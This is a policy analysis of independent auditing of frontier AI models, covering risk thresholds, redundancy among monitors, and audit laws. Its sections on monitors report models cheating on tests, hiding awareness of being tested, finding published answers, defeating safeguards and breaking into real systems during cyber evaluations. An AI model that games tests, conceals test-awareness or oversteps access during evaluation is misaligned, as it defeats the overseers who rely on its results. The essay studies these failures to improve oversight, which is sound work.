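The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would accept a developer's precautions if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. It sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Licensed IVOs would use the benefit-risk test when they assess the largest developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's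 *Section-by-Section Summary*. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, it was still in committee in early September.

Larkfield 3 would pass easily if an IVO only compared expected values. But the word "outweigh" allows an IVO to treat one $100 billion loss as worse than a hundred losses of $1 billion. The bill also defines catastrophic risk in detail but doesn't define benefits, so an IVO might have to decide whether Larkfield's profits count, and whether to count everything the model can do or only its improvement on existing models. Two IVOs could apply the test conscientiously and reach opposite verdicts.

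The test is lenient in some ways. It weighs all of a model's benefits against only its catastrophic harms. If Larkfield 3 enabled $6 billion of small frauds, they wouldn't count against its $5 billion of benefits, because no single fraud was large enough, though other laws might deal with them. The test also doesn't require a company to reduce a risk further when it could do so cheaply. A $1 million safeguard that halved Larkfield's risk would save $50 million on average, but the test wouldn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

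Several parties would help apply the test. The developer would name its own risk thresholds for judging whether a model has a dangerous capability. IVOs would propose their own metrics and methods when they applied for a licence, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether those were adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, says each of the largest developers would then hire a licensed IVO of its choice. This resembles the last row of the first table, except that the Under Secretary could refuse to license the most lenient monitor. If that happened, Larkfield's best option would be the monitor that accepts 1 in 2,000, and the Under Secretary would in effect have set a threshold without announcing one.

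King likes the bill partly because it leaves technical decisions to outside experts, so the rules can change as the technology does. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of the law, but a weaker reason to keep the threshold for acceptable risk out. A test can become obsolete when a new model appears, whereas people's willingness to risk lives for a given benefit probably changes more slowly.

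In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the developer would still make the initial decision to release a risky model, despite its strong incentive to go ahead. The group does credit the bill with giving the government a way to halt a release. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter a release if an outside assessment finds the risk unacceptable, while OpenAI would give the government an advisory role.

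### Should companies, experts, governments or the public choose?

A developer knows its model best, but it keeps much of the gain from a release and would bear only part of a very large loss. Monitors have less money at stake, but nobody elected them, and those who study catastrophes for a living may worry about such events more than most of the public does.

Hadfield and Clark argue that such choices need democratic authority. They use the term "democratic deficit" for leaving political trade-offs to private bodies that don't answer to voters. They don't think every safety standard has this problem. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private organisation, developed standards for steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats. Everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, so Hadfield and Clark see little need for democratic oversight there.

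AI standards often cover matters people disagree about, such as what makes an automated decision unfair. The International Organization for Standardization has published statistical measures of bias, but Hadfield and Clark think judges, juries and specialised regulators should decide what counts as discrimination. Most of the experts who write the organisation's standards work for companies that will adopt them. The public can't easily check the organisation's AI standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of them, under a licence that forbids sharing.

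Everyone wanted fewer boiler explosions, but a stronger boiler costs more, so someone had to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Similarly, nobody wants an epidemic that AI helped to start, but people disagree about how much delay or expense to accept to make one less likely. Even a safety limit that looks purely technical may therefore involve a choice about values, which strengthens Hadfield and Clark's argument.

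Governments can set exact thresholds. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The two figures make the trade-off between safety and usefulness explicit. Larkfield 3, which refused 98.1% of dangerous biological questions, would meet the first requirement if the questions were comparable. But a limit on the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to check than a count of refusals.

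Hadfield, who developed the IVO idea with colleagues at Fathom, supported an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she emphasised that under that draft CAISI, the government's testing centre, would define acceptable risk with advice from security agencies and outside experts. A few days before she wrote, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Anthropic denied that the technique officials had flagged was dangerous, noting that rival models could do the same. Hadfield argued that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute.

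Anthropic's reply depends on what the model is compared with. Fable 5 might be dangerous in itself even if it adds little danger to a world that already contains its rivals. If every developer could cite the others' models in its defence, none would have to take precautions. The FRONTIER Act partly settles this question. Under the Act, information that people can already find elsewhere doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, but this exemption doesn't apply if the only other source is another foundation model, the general-purpose kind that chatbots run on.

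Asking the public directly also has problems. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that a majority may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a minority. Public discussion can help, but a company that organises it can keep awkward questions off the agenda. Anthropic once recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude's behaviour, which is a different question from whether to release Claude. Cohen and Suzor want people to have lasting ways to challenge decisions. These depend on people being able to organise and get information from sources other than the company.

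The most defensible arrangement is probably for an elected legislature, or an agency that answers to it, to set the threshold. Monitors would estimate the risk, and the public could challenge both the threshold and the estimates. The legislature could allow more risk for larger benefits, provided it stated how much more and whose benefits count. Most of the people at risk would still have no say in the threshold. For example, an epidemic that began with an American model could kill people in Brazil, who can't vote in American elections.

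### Can verifiers keep the facts out of politics?

Freedman, the head of Fathom, has argued that IVOs working to government standards could also "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl, who quotes him, thinks this is fanciful. He says that vaccines are safe but this has not protected them from politics, and that Freedman has no plan to prevent the same thing from happening to AI tests.

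They may mean different things by insulation. Scientists can measure a vaccine's safety accurately while politicians argue about it, and an IVO might do the same for an AI model. Scholl is right that this won't make anyone accept the findings. Politicians could also pressure the IVOs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve "acceptable" mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Since people disagree about what is acceptable, a new administration could punish an IVO for a judgement the previous one had approved.

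Freedman's separation also works only if verifiers limit themselves to facts. In Fortune (2026), he supported the FRONTIER Act because IVOs would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. That would be a factual question, though a hard one, if the law set a bound such as 1 in 10,000. But the bill would have IVOs judge whether benefits outweigh risks, which they can't do without deciding how much weight to give each. It would therefore mix the facts and value judgements that Freedman wants to keep apart.

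Even a bare estimate requires an auditor to choose how to treat uncertainty. Suppose she thinks the risk from Larkfield 3 is equally likely to be 1 in 300, 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 30,000. The middle figure is within a threshold of 1 in 2,000, but the average, about 1 in 810, is well above it. She could honestly report either. In a related problem that philosophers call "inductive risk", how much evidence to demand before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to get it wrong. The law could at least specify which figure auditors must report.

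Values also affect the evidence much earlier, when a red team decides which harms to look for. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares today's red teams with the early moderators of social media. Many platforms first asked their own staff to judge which posts were harmful, and the staff often underestimated harms to women and to racial and sexual minorities. AI red teams have likewise had to invent their own lists of harms, and companies rarely explain how they choose what to include. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4, but they came mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Gillespie and colleagues work at Microsoft, and their paper is an essay, not a study. They acknowledge that nobody has a clear picture of which harms commercial red teams neglect.

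A red team's choice of what to test can change a verdict even if everything in its report is true. Suppose a team spends 18 days testing whether Larkfield 3 helps with biological weapons and two days testing whether it encourages self-harm. The section on self-harm will probably be short, and readers may conclude that the problem is small. This doesn't make the findings about weapons less reliable, because whether the model gives dangerous instructions doesn't depend on the team's values.

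A weaker version of Freedman's idea therefore holds. A legislature can choose the subjects and leave the methods to the red team, much as the FRONTIER Act lists the catastrophes that count. Self-harm isn't on that list, but voters can at least see that and complain. A red team should still have some days to test whatever it likes, in case the legislature's list leaves something out.

### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the reasons

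People with different values can still agree on what to do. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people accept a decision or rule without agreeing on why it is right. For example, judges may agree on who should win a case but have different reasons. When the US Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines for judges in the 1980s, people disagreed about whether punishment should mainly give criminals what they deserve or prevent crime. The commission started from the sentences judges were already giving.

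The three monitors would often agree despite their different thresholds. If they estimated the risk at 1 in 100, all of them would block the release, and at 1 in 20,000 all of them would allow it. Their differing values lead to different decisions only when the estimate falls between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. Even then they might agree on a procedure, such as a majority vote or a month of further tests. A group that fears human extinction and an insurer that wants to price its policies could both support compulsory audits.

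Agreement on a vague phrase is less useful. As Cohen and Suzor observe, the consensus that AI should serve the public interest hides disagreement about what that requires. The FRONTIER Act's test may appeal for the same reason, because nearly everyone can agree that benefits should outweigh risks. A law worded that way might be easier to pass than one that specifies a number, but it would postpone the argument about acceptable risk until an IVO had to judge a particular developer.

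An agreement without shared reasons can collapse when circumstances change. A company that supports audits only because they help it in court may turn against them if the law removes that advantage. Such an agreement is also hard to extend to new cases. The Sentencing Commission could study thousands of past sentences, but AI regulators have few past decisions to follow, and those offer little guidance about a model whose main danger is that it speeds up AI research. To apply an old rule to such a model, people would have to discuss the rule's purpose, which they avoided doing when they agreed to it.

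Procedures are hardest to accept when a mistake would be permanent. A group that loses a vote over a 1 in 3,000 chance of a $100 billion loss can argue for a stricter threshold next time. It has much less reason to accept defeat if it believes there is the same chance of human extinction. A patient who might die waiting for a delayed model to help find a cure has just as little reason to accept a veto by the strictest monitor. In such cases, the government would have to impose a threshold that some people consider intolerable.

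## Do several monitors catch more than one?

A threshold for acceptable risk can't stop a fault that nobody has found. Sending in more monitors usually helps a government find more faults, but it helps much less when the monitors tend to miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose Larkfield 3 has 100 faults, and each monitor has a 60% chance of catching any one of them. A single monitor misses 40 on average. If three monitors work independently, the probability that all three miss a given fault is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they miss about six on average.

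Now suppose that a quarter of the faults are invisible to every monitor, and each monitor catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall (0.75 × 0.8), so a regulator who checked the monitors one at a time would notice no difference. But the three together now miss 25.6% of the faults: the 25% that none of them can detect, plus 0.6% (0.75 × 0.2³) that all three miss by chance.

| Monitors | Faults missed if they work independently | Faults missed if a quarter are invisible to all |
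|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 25.0% |

In what engineers call a common-cause failure, a single weakness makes several monitors miss the same fault. A milder version occurs when some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose each monitor catches 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, for an average of 60%. Three monitors working independently would then miss 17% of all faults, compared with 6% if every fault were equally hard to find.

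Comparing the monitors' lists can fail to reveal a shared blind spot. A regulator could estimate the total number of faults the way biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake, which is to catch, mark and release some, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the second example, two monitors would each find about 60 faults, with 48 on both lists. The usual formula gives a total of 60 × 60/48 = 75 faults, of which the monitors have found 72. The regulator would conclude that only 3 faults remained, when there were 28.

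A weaker monitor who works differently can therefore be the better hire. Suppose the third monitor catches only 30% of faults, but also catches 30% of those the other two cannot see. The three would then miss 19.6% of faults, compared with 25.6% if the third monitor were as good as the others and shared their blind spot.

### Do separate teams make the same mistakes?

In the 1980s some engineers wanted to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on the answer. This works well only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) by having students at two universities write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss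 it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two tests.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Using two universities didn't prevent shared faults, which turned up in programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Ordinary testing may also remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions.

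Some supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covered only one small program, and it concluded that extra versions may help less than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

No comparable experiment with AI auditors seems to exist, so nobody knows how often they would miss the same problems. But the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, had different backgrounds and had no reason to please a client, and they still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers deliberately look for ways in which several parts could fail together, and change the design to prevent it. A regulator could do the same by asking monitors to use different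 methods, instead of assuming that different organisations will.

### What do AI monitors have in common?

The monitors all depend on the same young science of AI testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to design tests whose results apply to other settings. If a model behaves well only in artificial tests, perhaps because it recognises them, three monitors that use such tests could all pass it.

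Monitors also share suppliers and tools. Irregular, a security-testing firm formerly called Pattern Labs, has OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients. For one of its tests, it invented a company whose name happened to match a real internet address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that internet access was on and that models attacked the real site in a handful of runs. Several customers' models were involved, so different companies announced the same mistake, and a reader could easily have taken their announcements for separate accidents.

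Not every incident last summer had this cause. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating them all as one failure, and notes that Irregular had nothing to do with the break-in at Hugging Face. It also describes a different shared risk. When Frontier Security, an American firm, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model found the published answers instead of doing the task. Frontier's own settings partly caused this, but published answers are a risk for anyone who uses the same test.

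Auditors increasingly use AI agents to run tests and read the results, because the records are too long for people to read in full. If several auditors use the same model, they may all miss the same problems. Using models from different developers would help, though those models may have been trained on much of the same text. Having people read a random sample of the records would be a better check on all the models.

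The monitors' overlapping staff and donors could also lead them to neglect the same harms. If Larkfield gives three teams the same incomplete logs, the teams may agree only because none of them has seen the rest.

### When a model cheats on the test

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a monitor can end up relying on the developer's evidence. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do software tasks that the model can complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, so the result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

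| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

The first figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The last figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

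METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This conclusion may well be right, but a second monitor using the same scores would have added little, because an error in them would have misled both. METR was also working under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

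METR found it reassuring that much of the misbehavior was easy to see and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave less, since the model might only have become better at hiding its misbehavior.

Apollo Research had a similar difficulty with the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo couldn't tell whether the model noticed tests less often or just mentioned them less often. Both monitors relied partly on what the model revealed about itself, so a model that revealed less could mislead both.

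### Several monitors, one model

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case because many outside organisations tested it. OpenAI summarised most of their results in the safety document it published with the model. On several questions, two of them gave quite different impressions.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cheat on tests? | METR: more than any public model it had tested this way | UK AISI: in 12% of samples, down from 15% for GPT-5.5 |
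| Is it better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5? | Irregular: slightly, with 28% success on long attack scenarios, up about 3 points | UK AISI: clearly, completing a simulated network attack 7 times in 10, up from 2 in 10 |
| How often does it show awareness of being tested? | Apollo: 16% of samples | UK AISI: 3.2% in one test and 9% in another |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Four private red teams: OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch | UK AISI: it defeated the cyber safeguards in every round |

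Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The bodies used different tasks, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats. On the network attack, ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally good, a gap of at least five successes in either direction could still occur about 4% of the time. It is reasonable to conclude that the model had improved at cyberattacks, but by an uncertain amount. A regulator with only one of the reports would probably have been more confident.

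The results on safeguards are the best argument here for having another monitor. The four private teams had worked with OpenAI on many earlier launches and spent more than a month on this one. AISI still often needed only hours to get past the safeguards. Someone who read only that OpenAI had fixed all the private teams' findings might have thought the safeguards were sound. OpenAI worked to fix each problem AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

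Before the release of GPT-5.5, AISI was unable to verify OpenAI's final safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI replied that its own outside red teams had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. That reply looks weaker after GPT-5.6 Sol, because a clean result from one set of red teams now seems a poor substitute for a test by another.

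Sometimes the outside monitor finds less than the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside evaluator, saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. The card also describes a separate evaluation in which Astra developed a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours, and OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities "Critical". "Hardened" may have meant different things in the two evaluations, but a regulator who saw only Irregular's result could have underrated those abilities.

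A long list of monitors can also give a false impression of redundancy. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biology, while Apollo looked for deception and sabotage. According to ITPro, OpenAI's embedded assessors also have mostly separate tasks. Dividing the work is a reasonable way to cover more subjects with few people, but if three monitors divide Larkfield's 100 faults among them, only one monitor checks each fault, and 40 are still missed.

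### What did OpenAI and Anthropic find in each other's models?

A rival developer has the skills to test a model and a commercial reason to find fault with it. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some outer safeguards so that the other could test the underlying models.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the right instructions when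 instructions conflicted, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini when testers tried to talk them out of their safety training. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke false statements.

Anthropic published results that flattered OpenAI, and neither company used the exercise simply to embarrass the other. But it's less clear how much either learned. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It found some of the scenarios more novel, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues argue there are too many possible scenarios for any one research team to explore.

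The comparison also had technical limits. Some of OpenAI's test questions came from people who had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so those questions could easily miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work well with that model. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning.

Both companies also used AI to grade answers. Anthropic had one Claude-based agent hold the test conversations and another score them, for Claude as well as for OpenAI's models. It hid the models' identities from the scorer, though in rare cases a model revealed its own. This guards against favouritism, but a behaviour that Claude doesn't recognise as a problem would go unreported in both companies' models. In one of OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

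Cooperation between rivals is also fragile. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models and alleged that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding successor. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) cautioned that the companies had not presented the deal as complete. Each company would test the other's commercial models, and neither would keep the data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. A contract might make access harder to cut off. But the deal would exclude the unreleased models that each company uses internally, and a competitor is probably the last outsider that would be allowed to see those.

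### Can an extra monitor make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists the three ways Sagan thought this could happen: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. The paper's computer simulation supported two of them, including common-mode error.

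Common-mode error here means that the added protection can itself cause the failure. A new guard, for example, might be a thief who helps others get past the other guards. AI monitors can also accidentally create the danger they are looking for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests that involved an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic found only six such runs among 141,006, according to ComplexDiscovery, but every additional team that runs realistic cyberattacks adds some risk of another.

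Social shirking occurs when people relax because they expect a colleague to catch whatever they miss. In the independent example, each of three monitors would have to fall from catching 60% of faults to about 26% before the group did worse than one careful monitor. With the shared blind spot, a smaller drop would be enough, from 80% of the visible faults to about 41%. Roughly halving their effort would cancel the benefit of the two extra monitors. Publishing which team found or missed each fault would make shirking riskier for the teams' reputations.

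Larkfield would overcompensate if it took more risks because it had more monitors, for example by cutting its own testing or releasing a model it would otherwise have held back. Three favourable reports look like strong evidence, so Larkfield could be most tempted to take these risks when the reports share a hidden weakness.

### Secrets, false alarms and scarce experts

Each additional team with inside access can also leak a developer's secrets. If every team had a 3% chance of a serious leak each year, four teams would raise the risk to about 11%. The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of teams, while each added team brings less benefit. In the blind-spot example, the third monitor catches only 2.4% more of the faults but adds nearly as much risk of a leak as the first.

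The two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026 were near misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of computing that a developer had given METR for free. According to METR (2026), its staff didn't notice sooner partly because their own tests use so much computing and partly because nobody was paying a bill. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models mounted a sustained attack on METR. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed some sensitive model output through a public website. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it.

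METR took security seriously before this. In February it had described its precautions, including limits on which models' records each researcher could see (METR, 2026). It has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems. A smaller evaluator might not be able to afford this, so if a rule required every developer to admit several teams, developers' secrets could end up with evaluators that have much weaker protection.

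More monitors also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a serious fault in 5% of sound models, three independent monitors will raise at least one false alarm for about 14% of those models. Someone then has to investigate, which takes time from the same small group of experts. Irregular says its evaluations typically take 48 to 72 hours, during which it runs thousands of simulations or more. Sending three teams to examine Larkfield could easily leave a less prominent developer unexamined.

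Sharing tools would reduce the duplicated work. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI called for more standard testing software to make such evaluations easier to run. But if every monitor used the same software, one error in it could distort all their results. A reasonable compromise is to share the routine parts, such as access request forms, and repeat only the tests that a release decision depends on. If Larkfield's case depended on one safeguard, a second team could test it with its own attacks and a different AI grader. The remaining experts could then look at risks that nobody had examined.

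## What do laws require of auditors, and who checks them?

No American law now in force requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, but Illinois has passed one that will from 2028. Congress has a stricter bill that it hasn't voted on, and six companies have signed a White House pledge that no court can enforce. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which already binds developers, though the detailed rules on outside evaluation are in a code that companies may decline to sign. Lawmakers have so far paid much more attention to requiring companies to hire auditors than to checking the quality of those auditors.

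### What binds now?

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than similar laws in California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

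The auditor will determine whether a developer follows its own stated protocols, according to the law firm Akerman. Suppose Larkfield promises in its safety framework, its published rules for limiting severe risks, to run a biological risk test before every release. The auditor would check that Larkfield ran the tests, but she wouldn't have to judge whether they were good. If Larkfield promised less, she would have less to check, so Larkfield has a reason to make its promises vaguer. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists subjects that the Act requires every framework to cover, including cybersecurity and the internal use of models. This requirement limits how vague a framework can be, but a company can still cover a subject without promising much about it.

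California does not require AI developers to undergo audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes the state's main frontier AI law, SB 53, as narrower than earlier proposals that would have required third-party audits. In September 2026 the state added two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) from 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Virginia's governor had already approved an IVO framework in April, as FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) shows. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, nevertheless calls SB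 813 the first such framework in the nation. Connecticut's SB 5, a broad 2026 AI law, includes an IVO pilot.

Developers with something to hide won't volunteer for audits, but these voluntary schemes could still be useful. A state that registers auditors and vets their methods now will have auditors to choose from if it later makes audits compulsory.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A signatory whose model could pose "systemic risk" must have qualified independent evaluators test it, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. The second applies if the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. The second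 exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it lets a company go without independent testing because of that shortage.

The code's terms for outside evaluators are more generous once a model is on the market. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the strongest version of the model, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings. This is close to the safe harbour that researchers asked American companies for in 2024. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

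The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, describes four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports of both. According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, requires no publication, and names no agency to supervise the companies. It suggests that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense.

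The table compares these arrangements with the two checks in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill whose definition of acceptable risk came up earlier.

| Arrangement | Who must be audited | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor sees | What the public sees | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers, yearly | The developer | Material covered by the Act's access rules | Results covered by the Act's publication rules | Possible fines if the developer broke the Act |
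| California SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot (laws without an audit duty) | Nobody | In California, the company that volunteers | Nothing, unless a company takes part | Nothing, unless a company takes part | Unclear |
| EU code (voluntary, under a binding law) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | The developer | The strongest version, chains of thought, and a version with few safeguards | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The Commission can request fixes or a recall, and can fine the company |
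| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | Recommendations, and possible fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Unredacted records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | Recommended corrections, and a referral within 72 hours if the danger is imminent |
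| White House Accord (pledge) | Signatories, by promise | The company | Unspecified | Nothing required | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

In every row where someone must be audited, the developer picks the auditor. This is the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

Unlike Illinois, the U.S. House of Representatives bill separates checking a developer's compliance with its safety framework from judging the framework itself. An annual audit would cover compliance, while a licensed IVO would continually assess whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. A developer that follows a weak framework could pass the audit but fail the assessment. The largest developers would face both.

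The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows that an earlier draft gave both jobs to one licensed IVO. In the bill, the compliance auditor doesn't need a licence but must have experience of working with frontier safety experts. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and forbid note-taking. The auditor's report lists any important departures from the framework and the developer's reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

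An IVO's assessment never really stops. It must report at least every six months, and each report starts a timetable:

1. On the first day, the IVO sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft that the government hasn't seen.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
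3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate.
4. By day 30, the developer reports to the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report that too. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an audit's conclusion should lapse when its assumptions stop being true. Assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which outside testers can't access.

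If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order to restrict the model. The 72 hours start only when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO worried about losing its client could keep investigating and never make one.

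The bill handles redactions better than the companies' own agreements do. The developer still makes the redactions but must describe and justify each one. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction in an IVO's report is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the original. Nobody outside Anthropic had that power when the company removed most of METR's best evidence in November. The rules for the compliance audit are less clear, because the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of the report under one provision but only the redacted version, on request, under another.

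Both checks also miss some developers, because they cover only those that exceed the limits for both revenue and spending. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion from investors, spent half of it on a powerful model and sold almost nothing would be exempt from both checks. It would have to report serious incidents, but no auditor would have to visit. A company that keeps its best model for its own research could be in this position, because it would have little to sell.

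### Will the bill become law?

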